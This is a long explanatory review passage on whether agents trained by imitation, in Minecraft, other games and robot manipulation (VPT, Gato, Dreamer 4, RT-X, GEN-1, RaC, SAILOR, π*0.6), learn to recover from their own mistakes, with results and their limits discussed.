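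Some researchers deliberately collect recoveries. For *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), four people recorded 3,184 recoveries from 413 failure scenarios in simulated robot tasks, totaling less than nine hours. These recordings begin after something has gone wrong, whereas the demonstrations in LIBERO, the benchmark it extends, mostly begin from standard starting positions. The number of recoveries is about the same as the estimate for all of DROID, which suggests that deliberate collection is a far more efficient way to obtain them.

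### Errors that writers delete

Text poses a different problem, because writers who notice a mistake normally delete it instead of leaving it in place and adding a correction. Ye, Xu and colleagues make this argument in a 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*, and conjecture that language models therefore see "little to no training data" in which a mistake is immediately followed by its correction. They suggest this may explain why models fail to correct themselves partway through an answer, but they do not count how often such corrections appear.

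Some kinds of text do show mistakes being found and corrected. In forum threads, people post broken code and others explain what is wrong with it. Revision histories preserve both the flawed version of a text and the improved one. Some worked solutions in mathematics try one method, find that it fails and switch to another. Transcripts of speech contain many self-corrections because speakers cannot delete what they have said.

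A model can learn different things from each of these sources. In a forum thread, the correction usually comes from a different person, after the flawed post is complete. A model can learn from this how to review someone else's work, but not necessarily how to stop in the middle of its own. Revision histories help only if developers collect them and put the versions in order, because a copy of the current web page contains just the final text. A worked solution with a second attempt is a much better example of recovery, since the same writer makes the mistake, notices it and carries on.

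Self-corrections could also be numerous even if they were a tiny share of the text. A corpus of ten trillion tokens contains about 500 billion sentences if the average sentence is 20 tokens long. If one sentence in 100,000 corrected the one before it, there would be five million examples. The true rate may be much higher or lower, and it is hard to measure by searching for words like "wait" and "actually", because they have many other uses and writers often correct themselves without saying so.

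### Whose mistakes the demonstrators repair

The demonstrations do contain recoveries, but these are scarce where researchers have counted them, and they start from the demonstrator's mistakes rather than those of the model being trained. Hu and colleagues consider this a serious limitation. They argue against asking operators to stage failures and recover from them, because staged failures may not resemble the ones a policy gets into. Instead, they have people step in when the policy is about to fail.

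The limitation matters less when different causes lead to the same situation. A cup lying on its side looks the same whether a person or a policy knocked it over, and a person's way of picking it up should work in either case. The limitation matters more when the model gets into situations that people avoid, such as a robot hovering indefinitely above an object or a language model endlessly repeating the same sentence. Even a huge collection of human recordings may contain hardly any examples of someone getting out of such a state.

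Gato is a partial exception because most of its demonstrators were neural networks, whose mistakes may have been closer to Gato's own than a person's would be. But their recordings were still off-policy data. Each network had learned one task or group of tasks by trial and error, whereas Gato learned by copying all of them.

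## Agents trained on large demonstration sets: VPT in Minecraft and Gato

VPT, which plays Minecraft, and Gato, which performs hundreds of tasks, are agents from 2022 that show how well plain imitation works with a very large or very varied set of demonstrations. Neither paper measured recovery. The researchers counted items and scores, so the evidence about recovery is indirect and comes from how long the agents kept making progress and where they stopped. Both agents are now mainly of historical interest, but developers still build game-playing agents in much the same way, and some describe what happens when those agents get stuck.

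### A clone of Minecraft players

Baker and colleagues trained a network with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on their filtered video. They then had it play 2,500 hour-long games, in which it chose 20 mouse and keyboard actions a second. It learned to chop down trees, swim, hunt, eat, and climb by repeatedly jumping and placing a block beneath itself. Players climb this way to get out of pits, but the paper does not report whether the agent did.

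The agent was far worse than people at tasks that need a long chain of steps. Making a crafting table, which gives access to most of the game's tools, takes a proficient player about 50 seconds, or 970 actions. Hired players made an average of 5.44 tables an hour, while the agent made 0.19, or about one every five hours.

More data seemed to help. Only models trained on more than 5,000 hours of play made crafting tables. After extra training on house building, only the model first trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools. However, the models differed in more than the amount of data. Those trained on up to 1,000 hours learned from the recorded keypresses of hired players, while the others learned from web video with inferred keypresses. The model trained on the full dataset was also about seven times larger than the rest.

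The agent's performance levelled off about a third of the way through training, although its predictions on held-out web video kept improving. The later training still helped, because models that had trained for longer gained more from supervised fine-tuning.

For one round of fine-tuning, the researchers recorded hired players who had ten minutes to build a basic house. The resulting agent made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and also made wooden and stone tools. Fine-tuning on web videos of the early game, which were already part of the training data, gave only 2.5 times as many tables.

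Item counts like these are weak evidence about recovery. If the factor of 213 applies to the hourly figure above, the fine-tuned agent made about 40 tables an hour, roughly seven times as many as people did. A player rarely needs more than one table at a time, and the count does not show whether the agent was replacing a table it had lost or making one it didn't need.

### Reinforcement learning from the clone

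Baker and colleagues next gave the agent ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, a task that usually takes a proficient player more than twenty. They rewarded it for each item needed along the way. A network that started from random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. Collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, so random play almost never succeeds.

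The best agent started from a smaller clone, with 248 million parameters, that had been fine-tuned on early-game video. After about 1.3 million practice games, it made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Hired players with the same goal achieved these in 57%, 15% and 12% of games. The agent's practice totaled about 194,000 hours of play, nearly three times the length of the video the clone had learned from.

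A less successful run is more informative about recovery. When reinforcement learning started from the clone without the early-game fine-tuning, the agent learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but it never learned to smelt the ore into iron, although the training videos showed players doing so. The researchers think the clone was too unlikely to try smelting for the agent to learn that smelting led to reward.

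Similarly, a clone may have seen thousands of recoveries and still attempt them too rarely to benefit. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs at least occasionally, so recorded recoveries could be a useful starting point even if the clone seldom recovers on its own.

The researchers also penalised the agent for behaving too differently from the clone. Without this penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 games, probably because the agent forgot skills it had not yet needed. Recovery skills may be especially easy to forget, since an agent that plays well rarely needs them.

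### What success in a long game implies

A ten-minute game contains 12,000 actions. If any wrong action ruined the game, an agent could succeed 80% of the time only by making fewer than one mistake in about 50,000 actions. The agent is much more likely to make many small mistakes, most of which are harmless or get corrected. For example, if the agent turns too far while lining up with a tree, the next image shows the tree off-centre, and the agent turns back. Human players constantly make such adjustments, so the videos must contain a huge number of them.

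Success in long games is therefore good evidence that these agents make small corrections, but much weaker evidence that they recover from serious mistakes. Many errors in Minecraft are easy to recover from, since a player who takes a wrong turn can usually find another tree nearby. Serious mistakes, such as dying or dropping a tool, can undo several minutes of work. Baker and colleagues mention these dangers but do not report how often they occurred or what the agent did next. An agent that makes iron pickaxes in 80% of games might replace the tools it loses or might rarely lose any.

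The researchers saw the agent return to crafting tables it had placed earlier. This could help it resume its task after an interruption, but it is also just an efficient way to play. A direct test would be to take away the agent's pickaxe partway through a game and time how long it takes to make another.

### The same clone before and after practice

Later Minecraft experiments come closer to isolating the effect of practice. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced the agent Dreamer 4 and compared it with several behavioural clones. Each agent played 1,000 hour-long games, starting with no items, and none could practise in the real game beforehand.

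Dreamer 4 learned in three stages. The researchers first trained a network to predict what the screen would show after each action, which made it a rough simulator of Minecraft. They then trained it to imitate human players. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on predicted rewards to train the resulting clone inside the simulator. The data in this stage was on-policy, but the simulator generated all of it.

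| Agent | Made a stone pickaxe | Made an iron pickaxe | Average time to iron pickaxe, when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, fine-tuned on early-game video | 0% | 0% | – |
| Clone trained from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 29.1 min |
| Clone built on Gemma 3, a vision-language model | 76.7% | 11.2% | 31.1 min |
| Clone built on the simulator network | 89.4% | 16.9% | 17.0 min |
| Dreamer 4 (the same clone after practice) | 90.1% | 29.0% | 13.3 min |

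The most advanced item VPT made was sticks, in 53% of games. Its result is not directly comparable with the others because it learned from web video and was not given goals. The other four learned from 2,541 hours of hired players' recorded actions, and a script specified which item to get next during the test. Those instructions made a large difference, since a clone trained from scratch without them made a stone pickaxe in only 8.8% of games.

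The last two rows of the table are the closest to a controlled comparison, because practice is the only difference between the two agents. Practice raised the share of games with an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%, and Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of games, while the clone never did. Success at the early steps hardly changed, and most of the improvement came in the later ones. Among games in which the agent obtained an iron ingot, the share in which it went on to make an iron pickaxe rose from about 61% to 73%.

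Better recovery could explain these results, since the agent had practised in situations that followed its own mistakes, but so could fewer mistakes or a more direct route. Any of these would also explain why Dreamer 4 found iron ore faster, after 9.9 minutes on average instead of 14.3.

Success rates can vary widely even when models have the same recoveries to learn from. The three clones trained on these recordings all imitated the same play, but their success rates for iron pickaxes ranged from 0.6% to 16.9%, depending on what each network had learned before it began to imitate.

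The practice also had limits that matter for recovery. Every imagined run started from a moment in a human recording, and the simulator's context covered only 9.6 seconds. It also tracked the player's items inaccurately. An agent could practise correcting a bad turn but would have had trouble practising what to do after losing a tool several minutes earlier.

The timing of the successes hints that recovery was still poor. Dreamer 4's successful games reached an iron pickaxe after 13 minutes on average, even though each game lasted an hour. If games that had not yet succeeded had kept the same chance of success each minute, successes would have been spread across the hour and averaged around half an hour. Many of the failed games therefore probably stopped making progress well before the hour ended.

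Some of those games may have taken place in worlds with little iron nearby. The script may also have contributed, since it was a fixed list of 25 steps with no step for replacing a lost tool. It also had the agent build a new crafting table at each stage, so the agent never had to return to an old one. Hafner and colleagues report success rates and times, but not what went wrong in the failed games.

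### Gato and the value of variety

Reed and colleagues tested Gato, which has 1.2 billion parameters, by running it 50 times on each simulated task. They scaled the scores so that random play earned 0 and the expert for that task earned 100. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of its 604 tasks.

Agents that behave very differently can have the same average score of 50. One might play perfectly in half its runs and get stuck immediately in the rest, while another might make mistakes in every run and recover from all of them, but lose half its points in the process.

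Training on varied tasks also made Gato worse at Atari. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44. The researchers suggest that a larger Gato would do better, but they kept it small enough to control a robot in real time. When they fine-tuned a smaller version on a boxing game absent from its training data, earlier training on other tasks gave no benefit, so recoveries learned in one game may not carry over to another that looks very different.

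A more specific obstacle to recovery was Gato's short context, the recent input it could take into account, which held only 1,024 tokens. The robot arm in Gato's tests had two cameras and took 20 steps a second. At full resolution, the two images would use 128 tokens per step, so the context would cover at most eight steps, or 0.4 seconds. A memory mechanism extended this somewhat during tests. An agent with so little history can respond to a visibly misplaced block, but it may not be able to tell that it has already failed at the same grasp three times.

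The researchers also made mistakes less likely by prompting Gato with part of a successful demonstration before each run. They did this because some tasks look alike, and uncertainty about the task can lead to the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. But the prompt also filled the context with expert play. A model that continues good play well and poor play badly would start with an advantage, so the scores are weak evidence of how Gato behaves once its context contains its own errors.

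Larger versions of Gato consistently scored higher than smaller ones after the same amount of training, in a comparison of networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.2 billion parameters. It is not possible to tell from average scores whether better recovery from errors contributed to the improvement.

The strongest evidence that varied training helped comes from the robot experiments, in which Gato had to stack one block on another within 20 seconds. With shapes it had not trained on, Gato did about as well as a clone built only for stacking. Gato's success rate was 66.5% on one set of shapes and 50.5% on another, compared with 66% and 39.3% for the clone.

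The researchers then changed the task so that the robot had to put a blue block on a green one, and recorded 500 human demonstrations. After fine-tuning on these and some simulated ones, Gato succeeded in 60% of runs. A behavior-cloning model trained from scratch on the new task succeeded in 1 run out of 200. That model usually moved towards the correct block and sometimes placed it on the other, but it almost never produced a stable stack. Gato's earlier training made it better at handling blocks. We don't know whether it also learned to try again after a failed grasp, because the paper reports only how many runs succeeded, and the researchers didn't test how Gato responded when a block was knocked out of its gripper.

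### Later game agents that get stuck

Game-playing agents have improved greatly since 2022. *Lumine* (2025) presents an agent that trained first on 1,731 hours of people playing Genshin Impact, an open-world adventure game, and then on smaller sets of instructions and written reasoning. It completed a storyline that takes people about five hours. An agent that plays for that long must recover from many of its own mistakes. However, the game makes recovery easier, since games of this kind usually return a defeated player to a safe place nearby to try again.

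*ZETA* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined failures to recover more directly. The researchers trained an agent by imitation on about 4,000 hours of human play in Grand Theft Auto V, a game of driving, shooting and missions in a large city. A separate language model tracked the agent's goals. The agent completed 20 hours of the main story, but the researchers list recovery after small errors as one of its two main weaknesses.

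The researchers' examples come from an earlier version of the agent. In one, a damaged car kept changing direction on the same stretch of elevated road, hitting barriers and other vehicles until time ran out. In another, the agent wandered among the racks of a clothing shop and tried different buttons but never opened the menu for buying clothes. The researchers give no count of such failures.

Restarting often helped the final agent. On 47 mission segments, it succeeded in 66.0% of single attempts but completed 80.9% of the segments at least once in five attempts. Every attempt at a segment began from the same saved position. In some segments, then, the agent could do the task from a fresh start but failed when it had to continue from a situation it had created. The gap of about 15 percentage points roughly indicates how much it might gain if it could return to a good position by itself.

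The agent sometimes stopped pressing any buttons and stayed idle. Lu and colleagues made training examples to fix this by putting five copies of an image, each paired with no action, in front of a recording of a person playing. The model trained only on the person's actions that followed, so it learned how to resume after a pause without learning to pause. Together with extra samples of selected driving and walking scenes, these examples raised the success rate from 42.6% to 54.9%. The researchers did not test the two additions separately.

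People also hold the same buttons down for long periods, so a model can predict their actions fairly well by repeating the previous one. Lu and colleagues gave repeated actions less weight in training, and without this change their agent completed only 2 of the 47 segments. An agent that repeats its previous action will tend to continue whatever got it stuck. General-purpose models can also be slow to change course. *GTAGym* (2026), which tested such models in the same game, describes one that hit a building and kept accelerating against the wall before it reversed.

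Some evidence suggests that more data makes models less prone to repeating their previous actions. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained models of different sizes to imitate up to about 7,000 hours of human play in many games. They replaced some of a model's input images with images from elsewhere in the same game, left its record of past actions unchanged, and measured how much its predictions changed. A model that only repeated its previous actions would make the same predictions after the swap. Except with very small datasets, the swap changed predictions more in models with more parameters and more training data.

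Scale could plausibly help with recovery in this way, because an agent has to react to the wall in front of it before it can back away. But an agent can react to the screen without knowing how to get out of trouble, and the researchers did not test whether the models that scored higher got stuck less often. Their comparison of model sizes by human judges could not show this either, because the judges saw only the best of each model's three runs from each starting point. That selection would usually leave out any run in which the model got stuck.

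To teach recovery, Yue and colleagues added human corrections to more than 8,300 hours of ordinary play. Following the idea behind DAgger, they let a trained agent play while a person watched. When the agent got stuck or began to behave strangely, the person took over, guided it back to a normal situation and returned control. The researchers trained the model to copy the person's actions but not the agent's. These corrections made up less than 1% of the data, and the main results do not show how much they contributed.

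## Robots trained on pooled demonstrations, and what adding recoveries changes

Researchers usually record only whether a robot finished its task, even though errors such as dropping a cup, and recoveries from them, are easy to see. There is therefore little direct evidence that pooled demonstrations teach recovery. In one small test that did count recoveries, the best of four models recovered from 8 of 26 failures. Experiments that deliberately add recoveries to the training data are more informative, and show that robots can learn to recover by imitation when the recorded recoveries start from the robots' own failures.

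### What the RT-X models showed

O'Neill and colleagues trained two kinds of policy on their mixture of 12 datasets from Open X-Embodiment. RT-1-X has 35 million parameters and was trained only on the robot data. RT-2-X, a vision-language-action model with up to 55 billion parameters, was trained on the robot data and a similar amount of images and text. The researchers ran 3,600 trials on six robots, mainly to test whether robots benefit from data collected on other robots.

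Pooled data helped most where a robot had little data of its own. On five small datasets, RT-1-X beat the contributing laboratory's own policy in four cases, and its average success rate was 50% higher in relative terms. Where a robot already had a large dataset, RT-1-X was too small to fit the pooled data well. On one set of skills, it succeeded in 73% of trials, compared with 92% for the same network trained only on that robot's data and 91% for the 55-billion-parameter model.

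Another experiment, more relevant to recovery, tested one robot on tasks that appeared only in recordings of a different robot arm. RT-2, an earlier model trained without the pooled data, succeeded in 27.3% of trials, and RT-2-X succeeded in 75.8%. When the other arm's dataset was removed from RT-2-X's training data, its success rate fell to 42.8%. Skills can therefore transfer from one robot's recordings to another robot. If recoveries transfer in the same way, a robot could learn from a slip made by a different arm in another laboratory.

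The RT-X trials didn't measure recovery, so they can't show whether pooled demonstrations teach it. A grasp that worked on the third try counted the same as one that worked on the first. Pooling also didn't improve performance with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, where RT-2-X, the model trained on pooled data, succeeded in 61% of trials and RT-2 in 62%.

The largest model received only the current camera image, which gave it even less history than Gato. Adding a short history of images to a version with 5 billion parameters raised success on the transferred skills from 14.5% to 44.4%. Part of that gain may come from better responses to failed attempts, but part may also come from better estimates of the arm's motion.

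### Counting recoveries on a low-cost arm

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) counted recoveries. The SO-101 is a cheap robot arm with play in its joints and jittery movements, so even a good policy often makes mistakes. They tested three vision-language-action models: π0.5 (a successor to π0), Wall-X and the compact SmolVLA. They also tested ACT, a behavior-cloned policy with no image-and-text pretraining.

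Each policy was fine-tuned on the same 100 human demonstrations per task, then run 20 times on each of four tasks: moving a pen, sorting coloured blocks, packing snacks into a box and inserting a pen into a holder. A policy recovered if it returned to a valid state after a failure and carried on without help.

| Policy | Trials completed | Recoveries, all tasks | Packing snacks | Other three tasks |
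|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56.25% | 8 of 26 (30.77%) | 6 of 12 | 2 of 14 |
| Wall-X | 51.25% | 8 of 39 (20.51%) | 5 of 17 | 3 of 22 |
| ACT | 33.75% | 2 of 31 (6.45%) | 0 of 17 | 2 of 14 |
| SmolVLA | 32.5% | 1 of 31 (3.23%) | 0 of 16 | 1 of 15 |

The percentages are imprecise because they rest on 19 recoveries in total. π0.5 had only 26 opportunities to recover, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 50%. Its lead over ACT is probably too large to be luck, but it comes entirely from packing. On the other three tasks, both policies recovered from 2 of 14 failures.

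Packing may be an unusually easy task to recover in. A dropped snack lies on the table much like the snacks still waiting to be packed, so a policy can pick it up as it would any other. In colour sorting, by contrast, no policy completed more than 10% of trials. A policy that can barely do a task has little chance of recovering from failures in it, and together the four policies recovered from 1 of 39.

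The counts also depend on what the researchers treated as an opportunity to recover. ACT failed all 20 of its colour-sorting trials, but the results list only seven recovery opportunities.

The researchers' descriptions of failed trials help separate noticing an error from repairing it. In 98% of ACT's failed trials, the policy carried on as though a failed step had worked, for instance by moving an empty gripper to the destination. π0.5 did this in 46% of its failed trials. But every policy got stuck repeating unproductive movements in more than 90% of its failed trials. π0.5 may be better at noticing failures without being much better at trying something different.

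All four policies were fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, so that data cannot explain why some recovered more often than others. The policies also differed in pretraining data, size and architecture all at once, and this test cannot separate their effects. SmolVLA recovered least often despite its image-and-text pretraining, so not every kind of pretraining is enough for good recovery. A test of scale would compare copies of one network with different amounts of pretraining, each starting from the same failed states.

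### Retrying that nobody taught

Some developers say that large-scale pretraining already produces recoveries. The boldest account is *GEN-1* (2026), in which the robotics company Generalist announces a model pretrained on more than half a million hours of recordings from people who wore inexpensive devices while handling objects. The pretraining recordings include no robot data. The company then adapts the model to each task with about one hour of robot data.

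In one example, a robot is sorting car parts into kits when a bump shifts a washer in its grip. The robot may put the washer down and grasp it again, push it partway into a slot to adjust its grip, or bring in its other hand. Generalist describes such behaviours as "well outside the training distribution" and refers to recoveries "not explicitly trained for".

The announcement supports these claims with videos and descriptions. It reports success rates but doesn't count mistakes or recoveries. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones), GEN-1 averaged 99%, the earlier model GEN-0 averaged 64%, and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining averaged 19%. The difference between the last two is good evidence that pretraining on people's movements helps robots succeed.

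The robot also packed more than 1,800 blocks in a row without help. If it fumbled one block in a hundred and never recovered, the chance of 1,800 successes in a row would be about one in 70 million. The robot must therefore fumble far less often than that or recover from most of its fumbles, but the success count can't show which.

GEN-1 also differs from GEN-0 in more than scale. It uses reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques at run time, any of which could have taught it to retry.

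Even if pretraining was responsible, a behaviour that was "not explicitly trained for" may still appear in the data. People who handle objects for half a million hours will drop many of them and pick them up again. If the model learned to regrasp a washer from such moments, large-scale data would have taught it to recover, as hoped, but the behaviour would lie within its training data. Nobody outside Generalist can easily check this. The company notes that a robot that improvises like this may also do things its user does not want.

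A later model from the same company would make a cleaner test. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on short tasks after the model sees a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. A demonstration that short can hardly show how to recover from more than one mistake, so if the robot recovers from several kinds, it almost certainly learned to do so in earlier training.

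Hu and colleagues accept that vision-language-action models have sometimes recovered from their own errors, but consider it unclear whether this behaviour emerges systematically. *Failing Forward* (2026) argues that models trained only on successful actions often fail to recover from errors because they have no experience of correcting them.

### Backing off and trying again

Hu and colleagues' method, RaC, supplies that experience on purpose. It works as follows:

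1. People record complete demonstrations, and the researchers train a first policy on them by cloning.
2. The policy runs while a person watches. When failure looks imminent, the person presses a button on a virtual-reality controller and takes over.
3. The person moves the robot back to a familiar position. A coloured overlay on the camera image shows where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations.
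4. From there, the person completes the step that was going wrong.
5. The run ends, even if later steps of the task remain. The researchers add the person's actions to the training data, train the policy again and start another round.

The researchers train on the robot's own actions only when it completed the whole task without help. The policy therefore trains on the situations its mistakes led to without learning to copy the mistakes. The researchers end the run early because later steps would otherwise start from situations a person had partly arranged, which differ somewhat from those the policy will meet when it works alone. Ending early also lets them spend more effort on the first steps, which the robot has to get right before the later ones matter.

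The network still learns by ordinary imitation, and at 368 million parameters it is small by current standards. The researchers used six rounds of interventions for hanging a shirt, ten for sealing an airtight lid and nine for packing a burger into a takeaway box.

Backing off helps because it lets the robot try again. Suppose an attempt at one step succeeds 60% of the time, and the robot can always return to a good starting position. Three attempts all fail with probability 0.4<sup>3</sup>, or 6.4%, so the robot completes the step within three attempts 93.6% of the time. The effect is much larger over a whole task, such as hanging a shirt, which takes five steps. The robot would finish about 72% of the time with up to three attempts at each step, compared with 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 8%, with only one.

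This calculation assumes attempts are independent, which is optimistic, because whatever caused the first failure is often still there. Suppose half the shirts are easy, with a 90% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. First attempts still succeed 60% of the time, but the chance of success within three attempts falls from 93.6% to about 83%. If the policy makes the same mistake on the same shirt every time, retrying doesn't raise the success rate at all.

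The robot also has to be able to return to a good position after a failure. If it does so only one time in five, its chance of completing a step within three attempts is about 65%, barely better than with a single attempt. Retrying therefore helps much only once the robot has learned to recover fairly reliably. Hu and colleagues expect learning to recover to take little data, because the robot can start a new attempt from many positions.

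The project's recordings show a robot repeatedly failing to get the hanger into a shirt's left shoulder, backing away and trying again until it succeeds. Across training rounds, policies with more recoveries in their successful runs also had higher success rates, and the relationship was nearly linear. But later policies had also trained on more data of every kind, so this correlation does not prove that the extra recoveries caused the higher success rates.

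In simulation, RaC's successful runs also tended to last longer than those of policies trained only on complete demonstrations. This is consistent with the latter succeeding mostly when nothing went wrong. In one exception, a policy trained on complete demonstrations kept pushing two parts together with excessive force until they fitted, which is not recovery in the sense used here.

### How much ordinary data recoveries can replace

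After training on 5 hours of data, the RaC policy hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. Hu and colleagues compare this with two earlier systems: ALOHA Unleashed, which reached 75% using 5,345 demonstrations (about 89 hours), and GR-3, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language-action model, which reached about 63.6% using 116 hours. In a separate filmed evaluation, the RaC policy succeeded in 48 of 60 trials, or 80%.

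These figures suggest that a little recovery data can do the work of a great deal of ordinary data, but the comparison is loose:

- The 89 hours are an estimate that assumes one minute per demonstration. They leave out another 3,313 demonstrations, of a messier version of the task, that ALOHA Unleashed also trained on.
- Hu and colleagues estimated GR-3's success rate by measuring bars in a diagram. That robot also had to turn its base to reach the drying rack.
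- With 60 trials, a success rate of 78.3% is statistically indistinguishable from 75%. Any advantage lies in the amount of data, not in the robot's skill.
- Complete runs that the robot finished alone joined RaC's training data without counting towards the budget for human data, although a person had to watch them.

A comparison within one laboratory avoids most of these problems. When Hu and colleagues collected additional complete demonstrations of shirt hanging on their own robot, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as training on those demonstrations. That saving is useful, but well short of the tenfold or more that the comparison with other laboratories suggests.

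The researchers also compared RaC with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person decides when to take over from the policy. HG-DAgger does not require the person to back the robot up first, so most of its recordings show people continuing the task from an awkward position. Training with HG-DAgger worked better than training on the same amount of complete demonstrations, and RaC consistently did better than HG-DAgger.

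Recordings that began from the policy's own failures helped more than extra clean demonstrations, and recordings in which the person first backed off helped more still. This ordering is the most useful result for the question of scale. In the simulated assembly task, ending the run after an intervention also worked better than letting it continue, even when people weren't told to back off, so part of RaC's advantage over HG-DAgger may come from ending runs early.

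RaC passes all three tests for recovery, including the one on the policy's own mistakes, so cloning can teach recovery. But the people who supplied the recoveries had to watch this particular policy fail, round after round, which is quite different from finding enough recoveries in a large set of existing recordings. Ordinary robot data contains few recoveries, since only about 4% of DROID episodes include one.

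Hu and colleagues did not try RaC on a large pretrained model and leave that for future work. Such a model may gain less from RaC if pretraining has already taught it to back off, or more if it can apply a few recorded recoveries to many tasks.

### More demonstrations or a search for a way back

Another approach needs no human rescues. In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) enabled a cloned policy to search for its own recoveries. Their system, SAILOR, adds a learned world model, which predicts what would happen after a given sequence of actions, and a learned reward model, which scores how closely a predicted situation resembles the expert's demonstrations.

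At each step, the cloned policy proposes a short plan. SAILOR generates 256 variations on it, uses the world model to predict the outcome of each, scores them and concentrates on the better ones. It repeats this several times, carries out the first action of the resulting plan and replans from the new situation. If the cloned policy is about to miss an object, a variation that moves the gripper slightly to one side may score higher, although nobody demonstrated that adjustment.

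Across 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a door, stacking blocks and putting a can in the right bin, SAILOR consistently outperformed a diffusion policy trained by cloning the same demonstrations. The researchers then gave the cloned policy more demonstrations on three of the tasks, and its success rate rose at first but levelled off after about 100. Even 200 demonstrations, roughly ten times as many as SAILOR had, did not close the gap.

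To test recovery directly, the researchers also let the cloned policy run until it failed, reset the simulation to a point before failure was certain, and handed control to SAILOR. In the examples they present, SAILOR completes the task from there. In one, the cloned policy had grasped a tool correctly but narrowly missed hanging it up. These are selected examples, however, and the paper does not report how often SAILOR recovered.

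Besides being able to search, SAILOR had the important advantage of practising each task for 100,000 to 500,000 steps, while the cloned policy never practised. The longest task allows 400 steps per run, so the 500,000 practice steps on that task amount to at least 1,250 runs, several times the 200 demonstrations in the largest training set. The experiment therefore compares the effect of more demonstrations with the combined effect of practice and search.

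Practice alone did not explain the result. Jain and colleagues also tested a method that used practice to adjust the cloned policy directly, with a learned reward but no world model, and it could not match SAILOR even with five times as much practice. Search also improved the cloned policy. At intervals, the researchers used SAILOR to choose better actions for situations from recent runs and trained the cloned policy to copy those actions, as in DAgger but with the search procedure as the expert.

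A plateau at 200 demonstrations of one task is weak evidence about the effect of a million demonstrations of many tasks. Jain and colleagues anticipate this objection, and they expect data from other sources, such as videos of people, to help a cloned policy even less because such data resembles the robot's task less closely. GEN-0's results count against that prediction, at least for success rates, since pretraining on human recordings raised its average from 19% to 64%. It is not known whether such pretraining would also remove SAILOR's advantage in recovering from mistakes.

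### Generated failures and separate helpers

Collecting human rescues takes time, so some researchers generate failures automatically. *FailSafe* (2025) generates simulated failures along with the actions that repair them, and trains a helper model on this data. Every ten steps, the helper takes control of the robot arm from the main policy and checks for signs of failure. If it finds any, it supplies corrective actions that the robot can carry out directly. The helper improved the success of several vision-language-action models on three simulated tasks.

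Generated failures take much less effort to produce than human recoveries such as those in LIBERO-RECOVER, but they may not resemble the mistakes a policy makes. The synthetic errors that Wu and colleagues gave to language models had this weakness. The FailSafe test is encouraging on this point because the main policies were in control most of the time, so the helper had to deal with the situations they reached. However, all the tests were in simulation and used new arrangements of objects rather than new kinds of task.

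*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) makes a smaller addition that leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. It uses signals from the policy itself to predict failure, and runs a simple recovery controller when it predicts one. The researchers attached this controller to three policies, including models that generate actions in quite different ways.

Helpers of this kind can make a robot more reliable, but they are poor evidence that demonstrations teach recovery, because the combined system recovers using a part that someone built for that purpose. Large pretrained policies that benefit from a simple recovery controller must lack some of the recovery skill that their training data was supposed to provide.

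### Learning from the robot's own runs

Reinforcement learning lets a policy learn from its own mistakes. A well-known example is *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model trained on its own experience for tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. An accompanying article, Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), compares this to how a person learns to assemble boxes. A teacher first explains the technique and then corrects the learner's own mistakes. The learner then practises alone.

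The training method, called RECAP, begins by training a network to estimate how well a task is likely to go from any situation, as *ExToken* (2026) explains. An action's advantage is how much better or worse things turn out after it than the network predicted. RECAP labels each recorded action by whether its advantage is positive, then uses ordinary supervised learning to train the policy to predict actions from the situation and the label. When the robot is working, its developers set the label to positive so that the policy will choose actions with a positive advantage.

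This lets the policy learn from runs that contain mistakes. Suppose a robot knocks a cup over, stands it up again and finishes the task. A plain clone would learn to copy the whole run, including the knock. With RECAP, the knock should get a negative label because it made success less likely, and standing the cup up should get a positive one, so the policy can learn the recovery without the mistake. RECAP can also use failed runs, which developers of ordinary clones usually discard.

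Physical Intelligence has continued to add practice to its models' training. The company's article *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for the hardest parts of physical tasks, such as quickly aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw. One reason it gives for using practice is that such behaviour is difficult to learn from demonstrations alone. Such precision may reduce mistakes rather than improve recovery, although a robot that tries, misses and adjusts is practising recovery too.

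Robots may be able to benefit from other robots' practice by imitating it. The training data for *π0.7* includes runs that earlier models produced during evaluations and reinforcement learning, as well as episodes in which people stepped in to help. People also labelled mistakes and rated the quality of episodes from 1 to 5. With no further training on individual tasks, π0.7 performed about as well as π\*0.6 models that had each specialised in one task through reinforcement learning. On two tasks, it completed more successful runs per hour than the specialists.

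The researchers then trained a version without the robots' evaluation runs. It did worse on all four tasks, with the largest losses in successful runs per hour. That measure is sensitive to recovery, because a robot that takes a minute to deal with a dropped shirt completes fewer runs than one that picks it up at once. It also rises with speed and accuracy, so it cannot show how much recovery contributed.

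A second version kept the evaluation runs but left out the information about speed, quality and mistakes, and it also did worse than the full model. Getting the full benefit therefore required both adding the robots' own runs to the data and marking which runs were good and where the mistakes were.

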